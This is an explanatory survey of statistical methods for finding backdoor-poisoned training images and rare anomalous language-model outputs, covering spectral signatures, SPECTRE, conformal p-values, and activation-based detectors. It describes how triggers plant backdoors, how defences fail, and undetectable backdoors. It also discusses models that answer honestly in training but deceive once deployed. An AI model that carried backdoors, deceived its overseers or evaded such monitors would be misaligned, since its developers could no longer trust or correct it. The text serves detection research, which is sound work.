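Higher criticism and the cancer statistics require a score for every item. A photograph has no obvious score, because it consists of thousands of numbers and can be unusual in many harmless ways. In 2018, two groups of researchers computed scores from a neural network's internal representations to find images that an attacker had planted in its training data. They and later researchers reported detection rates for small image classifiers and the attacks of the time, so those rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the arithmetic that limits how small a planted group can be still holds.

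### How a few images create a backdoor

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker who can add examples takes pictures from one class, puts a small mark (the trigger) on them, and labels them as another class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits. Apart from the note, these pictures look like ordinary stop signs, so the network can fit their labels only by learning that the note means "speed limit". It still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so testing it on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the problem.

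The trigger can be as small as a single pixel, as in some of the attacks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). A grey pixel near a plane could pass for cloud, and a brown one on a car for dirt. Anyone who compared the picture with its label would notice a plane labelled as a bird, but few people would check tens of thousands of pictures this way.

One pixel contributes almost nothing to the variation among photographs of birds, which differ in pose, background and light. It has a larger effect on activations, the internal numbers the network computes while processing an image. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the trigger perfectly predicts the label of the poisoned images. The activations of these images therefore become distinct from those of genuine birds in the later layers. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to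 detect when they applied their method to the raw pixels. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits, sorting the raw images into two groups gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 16%, while sorting their activations gave nearly 100%.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in which the activations of a class vary most. It has seven steps:

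1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the activations of every training image at one of the later layers. This list of numbers is the image's representation, R(x).
3. Subtract the class average, R̄, from each representation.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred representations have the greatest variance.
5. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
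6. Remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
7. Train a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The table shows four of their attacks that used 250 poisoned images. "Success" is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and the last column gives that share for a network trained only on clean data.

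| Target class | Success before removal | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Success after retraining | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 18 attacks of this size. It tended to miss more when the backdoor was weaker, presumably because the network had amplified the trigger less. The 57 images left among the birds were too few to recreate a working backdoor.

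The method removes many clean images because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If the defender allows for up to 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes. At most 250 of those 3,750 images are poisoned, or one in 15. Removing them did no visible harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also has no null model, so it removes just as many images from a clean collection. It can therefore pick out suspect images but can't establish that there was an attack.

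In the NIPS conference's published reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer feared that harmless outliers or natural subgroups within a class would mislead the method. The final paper includes a test with subgroups, in which Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and added poisoned pictures of cars. The method removed all the poisoned pictures in all eight runs. But cats and dogs each made up half of that class. A small natural group, such as fifty pictures of caged birds, would be a harder test because it could stand out in the same way as a poisoned group.

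### How rare the poisoned images can be

Suppose a share ε of the images in a class are poisoned, and their average representation lies a distance δ from that of the clean images. The average of the whole class then lies εδ from the clean average and (1 − ε)δ from the poisoned one. Along the line that joins the two groups, their separation adds

(1 − ε)(εδ)² + ε((1 − ε)δ)² = ε(1 − ε)δ²

to the variance, which is about εδ² when ε is small.

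Let σ² be the variance of the clean images in their own most variable direction. If they hardly vary in the direction that separates the two groups, the poisoned images have to supply nearly all the variance there. For this to become the direction of greatest variance, εδ² must reach about σ², which means

δ ≈ σ/√ε.

The required distance is 4.5 standard deviations at 5% and 100 at 0.01%. A smaller distance is enough if the clean images also vary a lot in the separating direction.

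Tran and colleagues prove that a stricter condition is sufficient, though not necessary, for the score to separate most poisoned images from most clean ones. If δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is now an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction, there is a threshold that all but a share ε of the poisoned images score above and all but a share ε of the clean images score below. This requires a distance 2.4 times as large, but they did not try to find the smallest constant. Their version for finite samples has 10 in place of 6.

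The last column of the table gives the distance at which a searcher who already knew the right direction could pick out most of the poisoned images. It uses the formula √(2 log(1/ε)) from the theory of sparse mixtures and assumes normally distributed scores. All distances are in standard deviations.

| Affected fraction of the class | Poisoned group adds variance σ² | Tran and colleagues' proof applies | Direction already known |
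|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 77 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 245 | 4.3 |

A group's rarity matters a great deal when the searcher has to find the direction from the variance, because variance is an average of squared distances and a rare group contributes little to it. Rarity hardly matters if the searcher already knows the direction.

The measurements of Tran and colleagues allow a rough estimate of δ, the distance between the average representations of the poisoned and clean images. Adding poisoned planes to the birds moved the overall average by 6.2, and adding poisoned cars to the cats moved it by 7.3. If there were 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots, δ was 11 times these shifts, or 68 and 81. σ was about 17 for birds and 14 for cats, judging by the paper's figures for the spread of the clean images. The groups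 were therefore about 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations apart, which is more than the 3.3 required when 9% of a class is poisoned but less than the 8.1 needed for the proof to apply. If the distance stayed the same as poisoned images became rarer, the method would begin to fail when they made up between 3% and 6% of the class.

These percentages are shares of one class, and 250 poisoned images are 5% of a class but only 0.5% of the training set. Examining each class separately therefore makes the poisoned fraction ten times larger in the affected class. Most text used to train language models has no class labels to divide it by.

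### SPECTRE: rescaling the data first

Spectral signatures can miss poisoned images even when they are far from the clean ones in a direction where clean images barely vary. Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the images are poisoned and lie 20 away in the second direction. The poisoned images are 20 standard deviations from the rest, but they raise the variance in that direction only from 1 to about 5. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the method scores every image along that direction, which doesn't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

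*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them until clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the two variances become 1 and 5, and the poisoned direction stands out. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean images (the covariance describes how much they vary in each direction), but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would turn both variances into 1 and hide the extra variance from the poisoned images.

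SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, repeatedly discarding points that are too extreme for a normal distribution and recalculating the covariance from the rest. Doing this for all 4,096 numbers in a representation would require far more than the 5,000 images in a class, so Hayase and colleagues first reduce the representation to up to about 100 directions, which they choose separately for each dataset.

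After whitening, an image's distance from the estimated mean is its Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the clean images vary in each direction. This distance can serve as the outlier score, as can the position along the direction of greatest remaining variance. Hayase and colleagues found that each works well in some attacks and badly in others, so they use a compromise:

score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

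Here h is the whitened representation, S is the covariance of all the whitened data, I is the identity matrix (which S would equal if the data contained only well-behaved clean images), and ‖S‖ is the greatest variance in any direction. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with surplus variance. Setting α to zero gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, apart from a constant, and a very large α leaves only the direction of greatest variance. They use α = 4 as a compromise. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 3, the direction of greatest variance alone missed 118, and the compromise missed none.

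The next table shows their results for pictures of trucks with one altered pixel, labelled as deer. Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added. The percentages are the backdoor's success rates.

| Poisoned images | Success with no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
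| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

Spectral signatures stopped working between 500 and 250 poisoned images, or between 9% and 5% of the class, close to the limit implied by the variance argument. With 125 poisoned images, it removed only genuine deer images and the backdoor became stronger, though some of that increase may be chance variation between training runs. SPECTRE worked down to 31 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the class. With 15, both SPECTRE and the attack failed.

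Other triggers were more dangerous. When the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, 62 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked 74% of the time. SPECTRE removed all 62, and spectral signatures removed none. Even with 500 of these images in the data, spectral signatures found only 19. With 250, SPECTRE found 248 using its robust estimate for whitening, while the same procedure found 105 with ordinary whitening and 2 without whitening.

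The appendix to Hayase and colleagues' paper reports exceptions to their conclusion that SPECTRE succeeds in every regime they tested. In one attack, they labelled 125 pictures of dogs as cats, altered one of three pixels in each, and then used all three altered pixels together as the trigger. SPECTRE removed one of the 125, and the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after retraining. The researchers suspect that the network had already merged its representations of the poisoned and clean images at an earlier layer. As with the older method, the defender has to guess the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm always selects one class as the target, even if nobody has attacked any class.

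### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues tried to determine whether a class contains any poisoned images. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, reduced them to ten numbers per image, and divided each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps the points in each cluster as close together as possible. K-means produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so a further check is needed to tell whether one of them is poisoned. One option is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned images usually split 85 to 15. A more reliable but slower check is to train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the missing images. If it assigns most of them to another class, they are probably poisoned.

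This worked almost perfectly in their experiments, all of which poisoned at least about 10% of the target class. With road signs, they couldn't create a backdoor by poisoning 10% or less. When poisoned images are rarer, the method runs into the same variance limit as spectral signatures. Cutting a normally distributed group in half along its most variable direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by 0.64σ². Splitting off the poisoned images reduces it by about εδ². The algorithm favours the cut with the larger reduction, so it isolates the poisoned images only if δ exceeds about 0.8σ/√ε. That threshold is 3.6 standard deviations when 5% of the class is poisoned and 80 when 0.01% is.

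Hayase and colleagues tested a version of clustering on the truck pictures, supplying it with the knowledge of which cluster had the higher share of poisoned images. It found 375 of 500 poisoned images in one test and only 54 of 250 in another. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where the poisoned and clean images don't separate well enough.

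### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

All three methods assume that poisoned images form a separate group inside the network. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence needs some assumption of this kind, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered collection tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat. A collection in which many cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect, and nothing in the images shows whether an attacker added the hats.

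A network can have backdoors even if no one has tampered with its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 network more likely to classify a picture as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a test of activation clustering on these natural backdoors. The score meant to reveal a poisoned set was no higher for sets that contained images with such triggers than for clean sets, and many clean sets scored near the top.

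Defence is still possible under this argument, but every method fails when its assumption is false, and an attacker who knows the method can exploit that. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean images together in the network's representation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) goes further, using cryptography to show that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one.

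In place of a separate group, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by what happens when one more example with the feature joins the training set. If g(k) is the network's average margin for the labelled class on images with the feature, after training on exactly k others that have it, then the strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

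They reason that a backdoor must raise g from a low value without poisoned images to a high value with all of them, so s must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger, and a defender would have just as much reason to worry about it.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affects a network's output on every other image. A search algorithm then looks for a group of images that strongly support one another's labels, and the defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of the data.

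In eight attacks, networks trained on the poisoned data gave the correct label to between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the removal and retraining, they correctly labeled 83% to 85% of these images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one to four percentage points. SPECTRE did much worse than Hayase and colleagues had reported. In one attack with 1.5% poisoned data, it left accuracy on images with the trigger at 20%, while spectral signatures raised it to 31%. The networks and triggers differed from those in the earlier tests, which may explain the gap, but a detection rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

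The new assumption can fail too. In an attack with 5% poisoned data, a random half of the training set already contained enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was near zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUROC to 0.99, but a defender who doesn't know how many images are poisoned wouldn't know which subset size to choose. A competing defence assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. It did about as well in most of the eight attacks and didn't require training the 100,000 networks.

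Khaddaj and colleagues tested no poisoned group smaller than 1.5% of the data, so their results don't show whether their algorithm can find groups as small as one in 10,000. The algorithm would also remove a tenth of a clean dataset, probably starting with images that share some strong natural feature.

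## From 2021: calibrated p-values for individual outliers

Spectral signatures has no null model, and higher criticism can raise false alarms if its null model is slightly wrong. A searcher can avoid both problems with a calibration set, which is a set of items believed to be unaffected. The scores of those items replace a formula for the null, and statisticians call the resulting p-values conformal p-values. The idea was in print by 2005, and from 2021 several groups worked out what happens when a searcher applies it to thousands or millions of items at once.

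### From a score to a p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, divide the clean data in two. They use one part to train an outlier score and the other, containing n items, as the calibration set. The p-value of a new item is

p = (1 + the number of calibration items that score at least as high as the new item) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration items score at least as high as a new response, the response's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

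The proof that these p-values are valid requires only exchangeability, which means that the order of the unaffected items carries no information. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. If the new item is unaffected and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks when it is ranked with the n calibration items from the highest score to the lowest. At rank j, j − 1 calibration items score higher, so its p-value is j/(n + 1). This is at most α only if j is at most α(n + 1), which is true of at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 ranks. The probability of a p-value of α or less is therefore at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

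The added 1 counts the new item itself. Without it, an unaffected item that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero. Mary and Roquain (2021) warn in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that p-values that are too small in this way can increase false discoveries.

The proof doesn't depend on how the score works or how it is distributed. A useless score still gives valid p-values, but they will be no smaller for affected items than for others. The score must not be trained on the calibration items, because training could make them look more ordinary than new items. For a single new item, the calculation is the same as shuffling the labels "new" and "reference".

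### Testing many items at once

Testing many unaffected items produces some small p-values by chance, so the threshold has to account for the number of items tested, m. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, flags an item only if its p-value is at most α/m. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α. A developer who plans to read every flagged response can usually tolerate some false alarms, as long as they don't outnumber the real failures.

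In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure that limits the false discovery rate instead:

1. Choose a target rate α.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(k) is the k-th smallest.
3. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ αk/m.
4. Flag the k items with the smallest p-values.

If we test m items and flag every one with a p-value of at most t, we get at most about mt false alarms. If k items are flagged, the estimated share of false alarms is mt/k, and the procedure picks the largest t that keeps this share at or below α. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses have p-values of 0.002 or less. We would expect about two by chance, which is 10% of the 20, so a developer with a 10% target can flag them all.

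If none of the items is affected, every flag is a false alarm, and the false discovery rate is the probability of flagging anything. The procedure therefore also works as a test of whether any item is affected, with a false alarm rate of at most α. But the guarantee only holds on average over many collections, and the share of false alarms in any one collection can be much higher.

### One calibration set for every item

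The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values aren't independent if they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all the new items will tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration items, the correlation between the p-values of two unaffected items is only 1/(n + 2). But across m new items, these correlations multiply the variance of a sum of transformed p-values by about 1 + m/n.

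This invalidates Fisher's method, which uses such a sum to test whether any item is affected. With three times as many new items as calibration items, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues derive a correction. Higher criticism would also need a higher threshold, because a count of small p-values is also a sum of this kind.

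The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that it tolerates a form of positive dependence in which a larger p-value for one unaffected item never makes large p-values less likely for the others. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof that conformal p-values have this property:

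- Add one unaffected new item, A, to the calibration set, and compare every other new item with this larger set.
- By exchangeability, A's rank within the larger set is independent of the results of these comparisons.
- To recover the original p-value of another item, subtract A from its count if A scored at least as high.
- A larger p-value for A means a lower score, so A is subtracted from fewer counts, and the other p-values stay the same or rise.

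Mary and Roquain prove the same guarantee in a different way. They also show that the false discovery rate equals α times the share of unaffected items whenever α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. A developer therefore doesn't need the version of the procedure that is valid under any dependence among the p-values, which would divide α by about 14 for a million items.

### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

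These guarantees hold on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer usually has only one. With n = 1,000 calibration items and a p-value threshold of α = 0.01, the actual false positive rate typically falls between 0.7% and 1.3%. Its relative spread is about 1/√(nα), so it is least predictable, relative to its size, at the small thresholds that rare failures require.

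Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values upwards so that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration items, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. Once the calibration set is fixed, the adjusted p-values of different items are independent, so they work in any standard procedure, including Fisher's method.

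They tested both kinds of p-value on seven standard datasets. The outlier score came from an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits of the data separate an item from the rest. Each calibration set had at most 2,000 items, outliers made up a tenth of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. The table gives the false discovery rate for an average calibration set and for one at the 90th percentile, followed by the average recall.

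| Dataset | False discovery rate, average | False discovery rate, 90th percentile | 90th percentile after adjustment | Recall | Recall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
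| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average false discovery rate was near or below the target on all seven datasets, while recall ranged from 0% to 98%. Calibration limits false alarms, but it can't make a poor score separate outliers from the rest. The adjustment barely reduced recall on the shuttle data, where nearly all outliers stood out, but cut it by more than three quarters on the digits.

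Testing items in batches can help, but only when several failures fall in the same batch, as they might if a developer grouped responses by user or by prompt. Bates and colleagues also used Fisher's method to combine the p-values in batches of ten. They modelled these tests on a simulation in which half of the items in each affected batch were outliers. At a stricter target of 10%, they found 60% of the affected batches in the mammography data and 97% in the digits data.

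### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration items, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the item being tested. Suppose a developer wants to flag ten affected responses among 1,000,000 with a false discovery rate of 10%. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for ten flagged responses is 0.1 × 10/1,000,000, or one in a million. Each of the ten needs a p-value at least that small, so the developer needs about a million clean calibration items.

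In general, 1/n has to be no larger than αk/m. Since k/m is the affected fraction ε if the procedure catches every affected item, the requirement is

n ≈ 1/(αε).

The required size of the calibration set depends on how rare the failure is, not on how much traffic is screened. Looking for a failure that is ten times rarer requires a calibration set ten times as large.

| Affected fraction | Clean items needed for a 10% false discovery rate | For a 50% false discovery rate |
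|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

These numbers double if the score makes only half of the affected items stand out. Bates and colleagues used a 20% target on their datasets. At that target, 50 calibration items would have been enough to flag a tenth of the collection, so their experiments don't test the method on rare failures.

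Mary and Roquain find that once n reaches about m/(αk), the procedure starts to perform as well as one that knows the exact null distribution. Here k is the number of affected items that could be detected with a known null. In their simulations, the change occurs close to this value. They also prove that in the general case, where as few as one item may be detectable, no procedure that uses the same scores can match that performance with n much smaller than m.

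If the calibration set is too small, the procedure may flag nothing. With 500,000 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is two in a million, and the procedure needs 20 items at that level before it can flag any. Only the ten affected responses and about two ordinary ones will have p-values that low, so the procedure usually flags none of them, even if the ten score far above everything else.

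A million calibration items is only just enough. If one of them outscores the ten affected responses, the responses' p-values double to two in a million, and the procedure again flags nothing. With ten million calibration items, the procedure would still flag the ten responses if nine items outscored them. The adjusted p-values, which hold for 90% of calibration sets, raise the minimum from one million items to about 4.6 million.

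Sets of this size exist in astronomy. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies in which astronomers tested 3.3 million bright spots against a reference sample of about the same size. They made the sample by reversing the sign of the dark spots in the same data, assuming that noise is equally likely to produce bright and dark spots. Language-model outputs have no obvious counterpart to a dark spot. A developer could generate millions of outputs from an older version of the model, but would then have to show that the older version doesn't share the failure.

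### Failures hidden in the calibration set

Suppose the developer instead takes a million calibration outputs from the same model and doesn't check them for failures. If the model fails once in 100,000 outputs, about ten of the calibration outputs are failures too. These score about as high as the ten failures the developer is looking for, so most of those ten now have p-values of several in a million, and the procedure flags nothing.

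If a share c of the calibration set consists of failures, even a perfect score gives failures in the collection p-values spread between 0 and about c. The procedure can flag them only if c is no larger than about αε, where α is the target and ε is the share of failures in the collection. With a 10% target, failures must be at least ten times rarer in the calibration set than in the collection. Adding calibration data with the same share of failures doesn't help. The method can therefore find a failure that is new or has become much more common, but not one that has always occurred at the same rate.

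*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that outliers in the calibration set usually make the p-values too large. As a result, the false positive rate falls below its target and recall drops. This holds as long as those outliers tend to score higher than ordinary items. If they score lower, they can increase false positives instead.

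Bashari and colleagues propose checking the highest-scoring calibration items, 50 in most of their experiments, and removing only the real outliers. Removing all the high scorers without checking them would also remove ordinary items, and new items of that kind would then look more unusual than they are. They tested their method on six sets of images with a target false positive rate of 1%. The last two columns show how much recall increased compared with leaving the calibration set unchanged.

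| Outliers in the calibration set | False positive rate, set left alone | After removing top scorers unread | Recall gain from reading 50 items | Recall gain if every outlier were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 79% | 96% |

They also tried using the 50 labels on a random sample to make a small clean calibration set. This flagged nothing, because the smallest possible p-value with so few examples was about 1/51, which is above 1%.

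Reading the top 50 of a million calibration outputs takes little work, and it might remove the ten hidden failures if the score ranks them near the top. But the proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the number of items read is at most α(n + 1), where α is the p-value threshold and n is the number of calibration items. With a threshold of one in a million and a million calibration items, that limit is one item. Bashari and colleagues exceeded the limit in one experiment and the false positive rate stayed on target, but their threshold was 2%. Readers must also recognise the failures, which is hard if nobody has described them before.

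### When ordinary traffic changes

Exchangeability also fails when the new data differ from the calibration set for harmless reasons. Suppose a developer calibrates in January, and a popular new game comes out before March. Among a million March conversations, 1,000 are about the game and ten are real failures, and all 1,010 score above every January conversation. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags them all, plus about 110 ordinary conversations, because its threshold becomes more lenient as it finds more small p-values. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are failures. The procedure has still met its 10% target, because the conversations about the game do come from a different population than the calibration set.

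Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a version of conformal prediction that corrects for some changes in the population by giving more weight to calibration items of the kinds that have become more common. It requires an estimate of how the population has changed, and it can't help with kinds of conversation missing from the calibration set. Recalibrating on recent traffic would remove the false alarms about the game, but it would also add any failure that had already become common to the calibration set.

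*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) applies a related method to hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) in short answers to questions. It calibrates on known hallucinations instead of clean answers, which gives a guarantee about recall. Nine examples can be enough, because by the same ranking argument, a new hallucination has at least a 90% chance of scoring above the lowest of the nine. But the guarantee covers only failures like those already collected, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

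### Learned scores and uses in language models

Bates and colleagues train the score only on clean items, so it can't reflect what sets the affected ones apart. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaDetect, which also uses the collection under test to train the score. AdaDetect divides the clean items into two parts and mixes the second part with the unlabelled collection. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from the mixture, and an item's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the mixture. Affected items occur only in the mixture, so they should score higher.

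The second part also serves as the calibration set. The classifier is trained without labels that distinguish the mixture's calibration items from those in the collection, so the unaffected ones remain exchangeable. Marandon and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate stays under control even if the classifier is bad, as it probably would be for very rare failures. It could learn almost nothing from ten affected responses in a mixture of two million unless the ten were very similar. AdaDetect has the same minimum p-value, now set by the second part of the clean data alone.

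Two papers apply conformal p-values to language models, but they test one answer at a time. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) computes several scores for an answer, turns each into a p-value, and uses a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide whether the answer is a hallucination. *SConU* (2025) compares the model's uncertainty about a question with its uncertainty about a set of calibration questions, and declines to answer if the p-value is too small. Both apply the correction across the scores of one answer, so m is the number of scores and a modest calibration set is enough. A developer using the same scores to find ten bad answers in a million would have to correct across all million, and would again need about a million clean answers for calibration.

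## 2022 to 2026: anomaly detectors for language-model outputs

A calibration set turns any outlier score into valid p-values, but these won't help find failures that the score ranks no higher than ordinary outputs. Since 2022, researchers have been looking for better scores for language models. Many of these scores use the model's activations, because a harmful output can read exactly like a harmless one.

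### Ordinary outputs produced for unusual reasons

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the problem with a thought experiment in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A diamond lies in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what the security cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict that the diamond will stay in view either because it predicts that the diamond will remain in the vault or because it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so no score based on the images alone could separate them.

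Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to reveal what it knows. ARC proposed starting with cases in which the diamond really does stay in the vault, and working out how the model's internal computation produces its predictions in those cases. That explanation is the "normal reason" for the prediction. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, the searcher checks whether the normal reason still explains it. If it doesn't, the prediction is a mechanistic anomaly.

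Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs, but a model may process an unusual input in the usual way, or a familiar input in an unusual way. ARC hoped to catch a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, then gives deliberately false answers once deployed. Those answers might look plausible, but the model would produce them for a different reason than its honest ones.

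ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find explanations for the behaviour of large models. Most later experiments use a simpler method, in which researchers record a model's activations on trusted examples and flag new outputs whose activations are far from these. This finds unusual activations, whether or not the reason behind the output has changed.

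### How the detectors compute a score

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which SPECTRE also used for images. For an output with activations h, it is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on the reference set. With only one activation, D would be the number of standard deviations between the output and the mean.

Ordinary variation across thousands of activations can hide a large deviation in a single direction. Each layer of the open model Mistral 7B produces 4,096 activations. If these follow a normal distribution, D² averages 4,096 for ordinary outputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. An output five standard deviations from the mean in one direction adds only 25 to D². It would have to lie about 16 standard deviations away in that direction to raise D² by three of D²'s own standard deviations.

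Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For outlier detection, researchers usually train the model on ordinary conversations first, so that unfamiliar ones have higher perplexity.

The local outlier factor compares the density of reference items around a new item with the density around its nearest neighbours. It is near 1 for an ordinary item and larger for an isolated one. This can help when the reference set forms separate clusters, because an isolated item between two clusters may be close to the overall mean.

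Researchers can also train several models on the same data and look for inputs on which they disagree. The models should agree on familiar inputs, because the training data determine the answer, but may differ on unfamiliar ones.

### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested detectors on models it had trained to behave in two ways. The models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use a rule of thumb that was only sometimes right when it began with "Bob:". The subjects included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts. The researchers fitted each detector only to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's.

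In the first experiments, published in December 2023, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's behaviour well. But a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with 16 names assigned to Alice's behaviour and 16 to Bob's. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names.

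The original detector did much worse on this version. Among the replacements that scored each item separately, the Mahalanobis distance did best, with an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A detector that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test items reached 0.94. It used SPECTRE's score, but rescaled the batch by the covariance of the trusted examples.

As with poisoned images, rare anomalies would hardly change the batch's variance, so this gain probably depends on how common Bob's questions were. EleutherAI also points out that all of Bob's answers came from a single strategy. If every failure in a batch were of a different kind, the batch might not reveal any shared direction.

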